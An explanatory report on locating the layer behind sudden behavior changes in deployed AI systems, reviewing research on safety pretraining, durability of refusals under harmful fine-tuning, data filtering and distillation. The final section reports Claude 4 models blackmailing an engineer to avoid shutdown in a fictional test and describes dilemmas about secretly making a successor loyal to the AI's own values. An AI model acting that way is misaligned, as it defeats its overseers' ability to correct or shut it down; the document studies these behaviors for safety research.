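# Which layer of a deployed AI system fails when its behavior suddenly changes

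## The layers of a deployed AI system and what counts as a break

A deployed AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a large language model together with the instructions, software and machines through which people use it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to predict the text that follows a given passage. Companies change these systems often, and sometimes their behavior changes in ways nobody planned. For example, an assistant that used to disagree with people starts to flatter them, or a coding tool begins to forget what it was doing. Users see a single product, but it has several layers. A company can change any layer without changing the others, and a sudden change in behavior can begin in any of them.

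### How text becomes behavior

The weights start as random numbers. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues text in the manner of its training text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as in an exam paper. Most companies publish little about this stage, but the Allen Institute for AI is an exception. Its paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every step in making an open model family, beginning with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text.

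Midtraining continues the same training on a smaller, more selective dataset. For Olmo 3, this was 100 billion tokens weighted toward code, mathematics and question answering, and the team included examples of instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training that has less data than the former and more than the latter. Each phase starts from the weights the previous one produced, so post-training always modifies a model that has already been trained.

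Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order. The company first trains the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and a weight update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Post-training uses little text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in midtraining and a related stage on long documents, and 45 billion in post-training, which is under one percent of the total. Token counts are a poor guide to influence, though, because post-training acts directly on how the model answers people.

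After that, the weights usually don't change until the next release, and everything else reaches the model as text. The operator, the company that runs the product, writes a system prompt that precedes every conversation. The scaffold, or harness, adds earlier messages, stored memories, retrieved documents and tool results. It also controls what gets left out. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026), for example, highlights a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning on every turn in Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI company Anthropic. The bug made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive.

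Serving is the last layer and is easy to overlook. The model produces a probability for every possible next token, and software on some machine has to compute those probabilities and draw one token from them. Anthropic runs the same Claude models on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google. InfoQ (2025) describes a few weeks of problems in August and September 2025. A wrong setting on some of the Google-chip servers corrupted the output of three Claude models, and a compiler bug in the routine that picks out the most probable tokens affected another model for almost two weeks. Anthropic attributed the whole episode to infrastructure.

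### Breaks, drift and noise

All of this fits into one expression. Let $W$ stand for the weights, $S$ for the system prompt and $C$ for the rest of the context, which includes the user's message and whatever the scaffold puts around it. The answer $y$ is then a random draw from

$$P_v(y \mid W, S, C)$$

where the subscript $v$ marks the serving setup that does the computing and the drawing. Training changes $W$, the operator's edits change $S$, and the scaffold changes $C$. Even when all of them stay the same, one question can get different answers on different days, so a single strange answer proves very little.

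A trait is therefore a rate. Take a fixed set of test inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, send each through the system, and average the probability that the answer shows the behavior in question:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr\big(\text{the answer shows the behavior} \mid W, S, C(x_i)\big)$$

The inputs $x_i$ are what the user types, and $C(x_i)$ is what the scaffold turns them into. A tester who sends questions straight to the model, bypassing the product, has replaced the product's scaffold with their own and will miss any fault in the product's.

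A break is a lasting jump in $R$ between two dates or versions that is too large to be due to chance. Suppose a tester sends the same 1,000 harmful requests to three assistants every week and records each assistant's harmful-compliance rate, the share of requests it fulfils. The figures in this example are invented.

| Week | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
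| 2 | 3.6% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 8.8% | 12.3% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 10.2% | 11.8% |
| 6 | 4.0% | 12.1% | 12.1% |

With a true rate of 4%, the standard error of one weekly result is $\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.96 / 1000}$, or about 0.6 percentage points, so two results can easily differ by 1.7 points by chance. This slightly overstates the noise, because the tester reuses the same requests and the assistant refuses some of them nearly every time. Assistant A shows only noise. Assistant B drifts, since its rate triples even though chance could explain each weekly step. Assistant C breaks between weeks 3 and 4. B and C end up equally bad, but asking what somebody changed in a particular week makes sense only for C. If C had returned to 4% in week 5 on its own, the change would have been an episode rather than a break.

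Real data are messier, partly because a fault may affect only some of the traffic. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a bug introduced on August 5, 2025 sent about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for a different context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). An unrelated load-balancing change on August 29 raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. If misrouted requests in the invented example led to harmful compliance 54% of the time instead of 4%, misrouting 0.8% of requests would raise the overall rate by 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from noise. Misrouting 16% would raise it by 8 points. A tester watching the average would date the break to the end of August and look for a cause there, more than three weeks after the bug was introduced.

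Overlapping faults make diagnosis harder. Claude Code had three in the spring of 2026, each affecting a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, and Anthropic says that together they looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. The company had trouble telling early complaints from ordinary variation in user feedback, and its internal tests did not at first reproduce the problem.

### Three questions in one

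"The layer that failed" can mean the layer where somebody made the change, the layer whose weakness let that change alter the behavior, or the layer where the engineers made the repair. These can be three different layers.

One of the Claude Code faults shows how they come apart. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to make the tool less wordy. In combination with other prompt edits, the instruction made the tool's code worse, and Anthropic took it out on April 20. The change began in the prompt, and so did the repair. But a sentence in a prompt does nothing by itself. If $S'$ is the edited prompt, the effect of the edit on a trait is

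$$R(W, S', C) - R(W, S, C)$$

The weights are the same in both terms, so they cannot be what changed, but they still determine how large the difference is. A base model might have treated the new line as more text to continue. A model with different post-training might have shortened its explanations and left its code alone. Post-training had taught these models to act on whatever the operator writes, which is how a request for brevity could affect the quality of the code.

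Operators want a model that follows the system prompt, so obedience itself is not a defect. The narrower weakness is that an instruction about length could also make the model's coding less careful. This weakness was not limited to one set of weights, since Anthropic lists Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 as affected by the edit. Willison wrote of the whole episode that the models themselves were not to blame. He is right about where the changes were made (his "harness" covers the system prompt as well as the scaffold), but that leaves open whether other weights would have produced better results with the same edits.

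Where a problem is fixed is weak evidence of where it began, because engineers first change whatever they can change fastest. After OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT began flattering its users. The flattery came from post-training, but OpenAI first reduced it by editing the system prompt, then restored the earlier version of the model. A repair that only removes the trigger leaves the underlying weakness in place, and another edit can trigger it again.

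### What keeps a trait in place

Whether a trait survives the next change depends on its anchor, which is whatever holds it steady when other parts of the system change. The philosopher Richard Boyd developed a version of this idea for natural kinds, the groupings that science finds in nature. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) explains his view, members of a species resemble one another because mechanisms keep their properties clustered. Animals exchange genes within a population, and predators eat those whose coloring gives them away, so deviations seldom last. A biologist can therefore study some members and expect the same of the rest. The same inference works for successive versions of an AI system only if they share something that holds the trait in place, such as the same pretrained weights, the same reward signal, or a test that blocks a release when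 the refusal rate changes. Without an anchor, a refusal rate measured in March gives little reason to expect the same rate in April. Carl Craver objects to Boyd's account because deciding where one mechanism ends and another begins is partly a matter of convention, and the loose boundary of midtraining suggests the same problem for layers. Slater (2015) argues in *Natural Kindness* that mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the stability of the cluster is what matters. A long run of steady test results does give some reason for confidence, even if nobody knows the cause. But if the company never changed the anchoring layer during that run, the results are little help in predicting what will happen when it does.

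For traits that training put in place, there is a direct measure of how well they last. Suppose a developer trains a model for safety and afterwards trains it again to be more helpful. The retained fraction is the share of the safety gain that is left at the end:

$$\frac{\text{safety after both stages} - \text{safety with helpfulness training only}}{\text{safety after safety training only} - \text{safety with helpfulness training only}}$$

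Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests after safety training alone, 40 after helpfulness training alone, and 80 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. The fraction of the safety gain that remains is (80 − 40) / (90 − 40), or 0.8. A value of 1 means the later training removed none of the gain, and 0 means it removed all of it. Plaut (2026) calls this fraction persistence in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* and found an average of 0.84 in his experiments. He uses the helpfulness-only model as the baseline because it shows where the later training leads without earlier safety training. The original model's score would be a less suitable baseline because it reflects choices its makers had already made.

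If safety training achieved little to begin with, the denominator is close to zero and the fraction can take almost any value. The fraction also measures durability rather than safety. A model that refuses 20 out of 100 harmful requests after safety training alone, 10 after helpfulness training alone and 18 after both also scores 0.8, yet it still fulfils 82 of them. A system prompt or scaffold has no trained-in gain to retain, so the comparison has to be between the trait's rate before and after a change.

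Layers also differ in how much they cost to change. Ettinger and colleagues report that training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Pretraining, midtraining and the long-document stage took about 47 of those days. Post-training took nine, partly because the team ran its stages several times to find good settings. Changing one stage means rerunning every stage after it. New pretraining data means starting over, while a new midtraining mix means about a day and a half of midtraining, a day on long documents and the nine days of post-training, roughly a fifth of the full schedule. Frontier models cost far more to train, and the proportions may differ. Editing a prompt requires no training, and someone who already has the finished weights can still change a lot with much less compute. Plaut needed roughly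 20 GPU-hours for each training run, including evaluation, on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

Changes also differ in whether, and how soon, people outside the company can notice them. A new model name is easy to notice, but new weights do not always come with one. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, each with new post-training. Edits to prompts and scaffolds can be even harder to notice. Anthropic introduced the Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning in a change on March 26, 2026, and added the instruction to be less wordy on April 16. It publicly explained both on about April 23, four weeks after the first and one week after the second.

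## Refusal and harm avoidance learned in pretraining

Changing the pretraining text means training the model again from scratch, so most developers add safety training later, in post-training. But further training, even on harmless data, can weaken the refusals learned in post-training. A few research groups have therefore tested whether a trait lasts longer if the model learns it during pretraining. They rewrote or removed part of the pretraining text, trained models on the result, and then tried to undo the trait.

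### Putting safety into the text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) give the fullest recipe in *Safety Pretraining*, and used it to build SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They first scored web documents for harm, from 0 for safe to 5 for the worst. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored a sample and gave a short reason for each score. Two cheaper classifiers then scored the full collection: a 7-billion-parameter language model given the same instructions, and a much smaller text classifier trained on scored examples. The team kept the higher of the two scores because it preferred flagging a harmless page to missing a harmful one. Some models the team tried for this job flagged far too much. One gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorized sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation, apparently because the article joked about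 the sun.

Documents scored as safe stayed unchanged. If a document scored 1 to 3, another language model rewrote it in one of a dozen formats, such as a podcast or a classroom lecture, keeping the facts but explaining why the subject was sensitive. For instance, a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the racism behind it. The rewritten text came to about 100 billion tokens.

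A model turned each document with a score of 4 or 5 into a dialogue in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines, explains why, and offers an alternative where there is one. The team replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names and occupations to make the dialogues more varied. It then had a model turn the dialogues into short educational articles about the ethics of the request. The base model therefore reads many refusals and explanations of them during pretraining, before anyone trains it to be an assistant.

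The last ingredient is a special warning marker, which the team inserted at a random 5% of positions in text the classifiers had flagged as harmful, and never in safe text. The model learns to predict the marker like any other token, so the probability it gives the marker is a rough estimate of harm. Safe Beam Search, or SafeBeam, is a decoding method (a procedure for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities) that uses this estimate. It keeps several candidate continuations, computes how likely the marker is to come next in each, discards the half with the highest values, and continues with the most probable of the rest.

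The protection is therefore split between the weights, which link the marker to harm, and the serving software, which runs the search. Anyone who serves the same weights with ordinary sampling loses whatever protection the search adds.

### The school mathematics test

To test whether pretraining mattered, Maini and colleagues gave every base model the same post-training, a mixture of ordinary conversations and safety examples. They then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of harmless school math problems, and measured its compliance with four standard sets of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning. Because the later stages match, any difference between the models should come from pretraining. The one exception is that models that had seen the tag in pretraining also saw some tagged examples in post-training.

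The base models already differed. Given the start of a harmful text to continue, the ordinary one did so 44% of the time and the safety-pretrained one 11%. After post-training, the difference almost vanished, and all the models were close to zero. A company that tested its models only at this point would have had no reason to prefer one to the other. The mathematics brought the difference back:

| Pretraining text | Harmful compliance after GSM8K | Average score on ability tests |
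|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten documents | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | not listed |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus the tag | about 8% | not listed |

Adding the tag only during post-training left the rate near 30%, so the early exposure seems to matter. The extra safety also didn't make the model refuse more often on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful.

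Surprisingly, training only on safe text made the model in the second row *less* safe. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. But the difference is only five points. The four sets contain from about 50 to about 520 requests each, and if the published rate is their plain average, the difference between two models has a standard error of about three points. On its own, this result could be luck, but the drop from 38.8% to 20.0% is much too large to be explained that way.

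### What filtering can remove

The poor result for safe-only text seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which reports very durable protection from deleting text. The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens each, to test whether filtering the training data could produce models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. Their pipeline first checks each document against a list of keywords. About 92% of documents contain too few keywords to need further review and go straight into the training set. A small classifier reads the rest and keeps the harmless ones. Running it took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and deleted every document the keywords had flagged.

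They measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about related biology, leaving out questions that a model could answer from the choices alone. Random guessing would score 25%. The unfiltered model scored about 44%, and a model with the milder filter scored about 34%. Their scores on a broad test of general knowledge differed by only one point.

The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. The training ran for 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models that had learned the material and then received a post-training safeguard. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid that safeguard but had no effect on the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is still not many, and that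 an attacker who can run 100 can probably run more. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing time. The public dataset they used, along with its companion datasets and tests, cost its makers over $200,000.

These results don't involve refusal, since the filtered models had no chat training and so had no refusal rate to measure. The filtered models answered well when the context included a passage containing the answer. The protection therefore holds against changes to the weights, but a retrieval tool bypasses it. A company that filters its pretraining data and later adds web search could restore the capability without changing the model.

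O'Brien and colleagues also tested a small model from the SafeLM project, trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. The filtering made it only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning, and it was much easier to break with a prompt that listed examples of an assistant complying. They suggest that filtering works better on facts than on tendencies. A laboratory fact appears in a small number of documents, so deleting those documents removes it. Complying with a request takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn to do it from almost any text. This would explain both sets of results, but the evidence on tendencies comes from one pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models, and the researchers warn against assuming that it applies to large ones.

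### When the safety text should begin

SafeLM was trained on safety text from the first token. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), five of whom had worked on SafeLM, tested whether that was the best time to start. They trained four 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. Three received the rewritten documents, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of the training, and saw only safe documents until then. The fourth saw only safe documents throughout. All four then had the same post-training and the same fine-tuning on GSM8K.

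The best starting point depended on how the researchers generated answers with the finished model. They compared SafeBeam with ordinary top-k sampling, which here picked each token at random from the ten most probable.

| What they tested | Safest start with top-k sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After GSM8K | about 20% | 0% |
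| Optimized attack strings added to requests | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The result after GSM8K is less clear-cut than the table suggests. The favored start is about 20% in the paper's text, 0% or 20% in the caption of the relevant plot, and 20% to 60% in the abstract. The rates appear only as plotted curves. It is clear, however, that the safe-only base model was the least safe of the four under ordinary sampling, which makes the five-point gap in the SafeLM experiments seem more likely to be a real effect.

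Sam and colleagues offer two plausible hypotheses for the split. The first is that SafeBeam depends on a reliable link between the marker and harm, and the model gets more practice with the marker when it appears earlier in training. They also trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and it distinguished safe from harmful text most accurately when the marker had been present from the start. The second is that, with ordinary sampling, the model may do better if it learns general language first and then how to treat harmful material.

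The experiment varies the amount of safety text along with its timing, a weakness the paper acknowledges. A model that starts the safety mixture at 0% of training gets it for all 600 billion tokens, one that starts at 20% gets it for 480 billion, and one that starts at 60% gets it for 240 billion. The paper responds that more safety text did not consistently produce a safer model, so amount can't explain the whole effect. That is fair, but it doesn't show how much of the effect is due to timing. Measuring that would require giving several models the same quantity of safety text at different points in training.

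Starting later also lowered the score on a trivia test. The model that started at 0% answered 12.7% of the questions, and the one that started at 60% answered 5.8%. This is probably because the rewritten documents contain facts that safe-only text leaves out.

A developer may want to know whether the safety text could wait until midtraining, since a change at that stage in the Olmo 3 schedule meant rerunning only about a fifth of the work. Sam and colleagues don't settle the question, because even their latest start left 40% of pretraining to go, whereas Olmo 3's midtraining was less than 2% of its training tokens.

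### Handing safety to another model

If safety learned in pretraining can't be transferred to other models, every new model has to repeat the expensive process. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer it through distillation, training an ordinary model to behave like SafeLM on safety-related prompts.

In the usual form, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to reproduce them. Shang and colleagues used *on-policy* distillation, in which the student writes the answer and the teacher grades it token by token. At each position $l$ in the student's answer, let $p_l(v)$ be the probability that the student gives to token $v$, and $q_l(v)$ the probability that the teacher gives to the same token after the same words. Training reduces the sum over positions of

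$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_l \,\|\, q_l) = \sum_v p_l(v) \log \frac{p_l(v)}{q_l(v)}$$

The penalty is large wherever the student gives a high probability to a token that the teacher gives a low one. For example, if the student gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 as the first word of its answer to a harmful request, and the teacher gives it 0.01, that token adds 0.6 × log(60), or about 2.5, to the sum. This corrects the student at the point where it was about to go wrong. A student trained only on the teacher's answers may never see such a point, because those answers seldom contain one. To preserve the student's other skills, Shang and colleagues trained it on normal instruction data at the same time, weighting the distillation at 0.7 and the instruction data at 0.3.

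The main student was SmolLM2, an openly released model with the same 1.7 billion parameters as SafeLM but ordinary pretraining. The team then ran the GSM8K test on the following models, with harmful compliance averaged over the four sets of requests:

| Model | Before GSM8K | After GSM8K | Rise in points | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM, post-trained | 0.16% | 0.80% | 0.64 | 27.42% |
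| SmolLM2, ordinary safety post-training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 11.58 | 48.00% |
| SmolLM2, learning from SafeLM's own answers | 0.31% | 15.47% | 15.16 | 46.51% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy with an ordinary teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 14.04 | 48.12% |
| SmolLM2, on-policy with SafeLM as teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% | 5.00 | 48.20% |

The middle rows show that the gain needed both the safety-pretrained teacher and the on-policy method. A student that copied SafeLM's answers looked very safe until the mathematics training. Afterwards, both it and a student trained on-policy from a teacher whose safety came only from post-training complied slightly more often than the model with ordinary safety post-training. The nine-point gap between the distilled student and the ordinary one after GSM8K is about four times its standard error, so the choice of test requests can't explain it, though a second training run could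 still come out differently. The models rank in the same order as in Maini and colleagues' paper. The absolute rates don't match, with their ordinary model reaching 38.8%, but they started from a different ordinary model and the training details may differ too.

On-policy distillation only partly copied SafeLM's robustness, closing about 60% of the gap between ordinary post-training and SafeLM. With larger students from the Llama family, which split text into tokens differently and so needed an extra matching step, it closed about 47% of the gap for a 3-billion-parameter model and 31% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The distilled student was only slightly safer than the ordinary one when Shang and colleagues replaced 10% of the mathematics problems with harmful questions and answers, complying with 51% of a separate set of harmful requests, compared with 57%. When they replaced 20% or more,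 the two students did about equally badly. SafeLM did far better, but still complied with 23% of the requests when 20% of the data was harmful and 41% when 40% was.

They also used the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* as the teacher, to make another model forget the biology. Further training on mathematics raised the distilled student's score on the biology questions by less than one point, compared with eight points for a model that had gone through a standard unlearning procedure. But the distilled student did worse on tests of general ability (51% against 57%), a loss that safety distillation mostly avoided.

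### What the anchor costs

Earlier results suggest that safety pretraining did not cause SafeLM's low average ability score (27.42%, against 48.20% for the student). Shang and colleagues present the low score as a trade-off that may come with safety pretraining. But the control model that Maini and colleagues trained on raw web text, with no safety text, scored 27.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. SafeLM scored about the same, 26.56%, in the newer tests, while SmolLM2 with ordinary post-training scored 49.55%.

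The likelier explanation is the amount of training. *SmolLM2* (2025), a paper from the AI company Hugging Face, reports that the model was pretrained on about 11 trillion tokens, including specialized mathematics, code and instruction data. The SafeLM recipe used about 600 billion, roughly one-eighteenth as much. Nobody has trained a safety-pretrained model on 11 trillion tokens, so safety pretraining might still hurt performance at that scale, but these figures are poor evidence that it would.

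If distillation works as reported, it changes development costs more than any of the safety scores do. A developer could pay once to pretrain a small, safe and not very capable teacher, then use it in post-training on each new model, which would keep its own pretraining. The protection against fine-tuning would then come partly from post-training, a layer the developer can rerun in days, so it would be cheaper to add but also easier to leave out. A hurried team could skip distillation for one release, and the resulting model would pass the same safety tests until somebody fine-tuned it.

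### The pull of the larger training set

Elasticity is a proposed explanation for why the effects of early training should last longer. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) compares a language model to something that springs back after being stretched. Post-training pulls the model away from its pretraining text, and when further training disturbs the weights, the model tends to return toward that text.

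In this argument, prediction is a form of compression. A model that predicts text well can also be used to store it in less space, because a token with probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to encode. A token with a probability of one-half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Training on a collection of text therefore amounts to learning to compress it. The theoretical result is that when something disturbs the model, its compression of each dataset changes in inverse relation to the dataset's size, so compression worsens most for the smallest dataset.

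Olmo 3's smaller model was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 45 billion in post-training, a ratio of about 130 to 1. A change to the weights that saves a hundredth of a bit per token on the pretraining text saves 59 billion bits. To save as much on the post-training text, it would have to save 1.3 bits per token. If one set of weights has to compress both collections and can't compress both as well as possible, most of the shortfall will be on the post-training text.

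The weak point of the compression argument is that it assumes an ideal learner that accounts for everything it has ever read. When a developer fine-tunes a model on mathematics, the training procedure computes its updates from the mathematics alone, without using the pretraining text again. Whether real training behaves like the ideal learner is therefore an empirical question. The paper reports experiments in which the effect appears and grows with the size of the model and the amount of pretraining data. It also acknowledges that the proof depends on an assumption about how probability is distributed in the data, and that the experiments did not follow the effect through all of pretraining and alignment.

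Elasticity would predict SafeLM's durability, since its refusals come from the large dataset and the model would revert toward them. But dataset size alone doesn't easily explain other findings. The distilled student had the same pretraining as the ordinary SmolLM2, 11 trillion tokens without SafeLM's safety text, yet its harmful compliance rose less than half as much. Under ordinary sampling, starting the safety text at 20% of pretraining seems to have worked at least as well as starting at 0%, with 120 billion fewer tokens of the safety mixture. And in Plaut's experiments, 84% of the gain from safety training in post-training survived later training for helpfulness, so the model reverted only slightly. Elasticity may be one of several factors, and how a model learned a trait seems to matter as well as how much text it learned the trait from.

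The claim about scale matters most for deployed systems. If the effect grows with model size and data, safety from post-training should be more fragile in the largest models than in the small ones in these experiments, and safety from pretraining should matter more. Shang and colleagues' results loosely fit this. After ordinary post-training, the GSM8K round raised harmful compliance by 18 points in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 16 points in the 8-billion-parameter one, compared with 12 points in SmolLM2. But the largest model did not have the largest rise, and the Llama models differ from SmolLM2 in much more than size.

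### Small models and undisclosed filters

The models in this research are tiny by commercial standards. SafeLM's scores on MMLU and on a test of common sense are within two points of what guessing would give. The finding that safety text does not reduce ability is therefore weak evidence, because the model had almost no ability to lose on these tests. The harmful-compliance rate is also harder to interpret, because it counts answers that a classifier judges harmful, and a model this weak may give answers that sound harmful but are useless. A larger model might gain more from the rewritten documents, since it can follow the reasoning in them. It might also learn to tell a test from a real request, which these experiments didn't test.

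The post-training was also light. The models learned from example answers, without the long reinforcement learning that commercial assistants go through, and the later fine-tuning was one short pass through some school mathematics. A trait that survives this may not survive months of reinforcement learning. The evidence is also narrow, since almost everything known about *refusal* learned in pretraining comes from one group's datasets and models. Shang and colleagues tested SafeLM independently, but it was the only teacher model they had.

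Even so, the main comparison is strong for its size. Maini and colleagues changed the pretraining text, kept the rest nearly the same, and found a large difference that appeared only after later training. This is good evidence that pretraining can anchor a refusal rate, but it doesn't show that any sudden change in a commercial product began there, and for most products outsiders would struggle to find out. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. If a developer changed its filter between model generations, users would see the change only in a release where nearly everything else was new too.

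## How training text about AI shapes an assistant's character

SafeLM learned to refuse from text containing refusals. Ordinary pretraining text contains few refusals but a lot about AI, including novels in which a computer turns on its crew, news stories about chatbots, and papers on how a future system might deceive its makers. A model could learn from this text how an AI behaves, and may behave the same way once post-training makes it an AI assistant. Researchers call the harmful version of this self-fulfilling misalignment. Misalignment means acting against the intentions of the people responsible for the system, for instance by deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

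Given a passage that opens with "You are an AI" and describes a dilemma, a base model predicts what such a character would do next. Much of the evidence for that prediction comes from descriptions of AI systems in its training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) calls the resulting range of likely behavior the model's alignment prior.

Anthropic attributes a fault in its own models to what they learned from stories about AI. In a test with a fictional scenario, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a gap in safety training, which was nearly all ordinary chat. The paper argues that the model, facing a situation its safety training didn't cover, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and did what AIs in stories do. On a related test, Claude Sonnet 4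 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. That result fits the explanation but doesn't show which text the model learned from. Showing that requires changing the text and training a model again.

### Four models and 4,174 dilemmas

Tice and colleagues did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, training each on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. A full run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, which they price at about $35,000.

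One model was trained on the unchanged text. For another, a keyword filter removed documents that named AI companies or fictional villains such as HAL 9000, or that paired a word like "robot" with a word like "kills". The filter removed about 9% of the pretraining text, which the team replaced by repeating other documents. Two more models were trained on the full text plus synthetic documents about AI, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI behaves well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's.

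The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the AI is designing its own successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The bad option always offers something useful to an AI with goals of its own, such as survival or resources. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from published writing on AI safety. For 2,671 of them, other language models then wrote the training documents, about 2,800 of each kind per scenario, in forms such as news reports, lectures and film plots. The other 1,503 scenarios were based on a textbook. The training documents don't cover these, so they show whether the effect extends to new situations.

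All the models then went through the same post-training, which used 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the share of misaligned choices on the scenarios with matching documents. It also includes models that received the synthetic documents only near the end of training.

| Change to the training text | Base model | Post-trained, prompt says "AI assistant" | Post-trained, prompt says "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
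|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| AI text filtered out | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Good-AI documents throughout | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Good-AI documents in midtraining only | 6% | 20% | 14% |
| Good-AI documents in a final billion tokens | 1% | 14% | 9% |
| Bad-AI documents throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Bad-AI documents in midtraining only | 67% | 47% | 42% |
| Bad-AI documents in a final billion tokens | 74% | 48% | 43% |

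Including text about well-behaved AIs throughout training cut the base model's rate from 45% to 9%. After identical post-training, and with the most favorable prompt, the rates were 34% without that text and 9% with it. On the textbook scenarios, the base model's rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the model had done more than memorize answers. Adding good examples helped much more than filtering. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered training data contained very few examples of AIs facing serious choices, which left the model little to learn from.

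The unfiltered model's starting figure of 45% may mean that it had no settled expectation of what an AI would do, rather than that it expected betrayal. The figure is close to the 50% that guessing would give. Always picking the first option would also give 50%, because the team asked every question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. The unfiltered model also had a stronger preference for one position than any of the other models.

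A model can also reach a low rate of misaligned choices without these documents. Tice and colleagues put the same questions to two openly released 7-billion-parameter models from the Allen Institute, Olmo 2 and Olmo 3. With the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, Olmo 2 made the misaligned choice 8% of the time and Olmo 3 13%. Both scored higher on ability tests than any model in the experiment. Stronger models may therefore learn some of what the documents taught without them.

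A more basic limit is that two-choice questions measure only which of two stated actions the model rates as more fitting for an AI. A deployed assistant has to detect the dilemma itself, perhaps hours into a task, and then act. Models of this size can't do such tasks well enough to be tested on them.

### When the model reads it

Surprisingly, the model that read bad-AI documents throughout training ended up less misaligned after post-training than the unfiltered model, at 21% against 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with bad behavior is easier to train out of it, much as Maini and colleagues argued about models that had read only safe text. But when the documents came only near the end of training, the rate after post-training was 42% or 43%, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. The model that saw them throughout training had about eleven times as many bad-AI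 tokens, most of them long before post-training, and either difference could matter. Its misalignment rate also dropped sharply early in midtraining, while the proportion of bad-AI documents stayed the same. The team found no error that would explain this. Each row of the table comes from a single training run, so chance could also have played a part.

Half a billion tokens of good-AI text, mixed into a final billion tokens of training, shifted the base model more than five billion tokens of such text did when spread through the whole run. If compute is proportional to tokens, that final stage would take fewer than 40 of the 20,000 chip-hours, but the developer would still have to write the documents and repeat the post-training.

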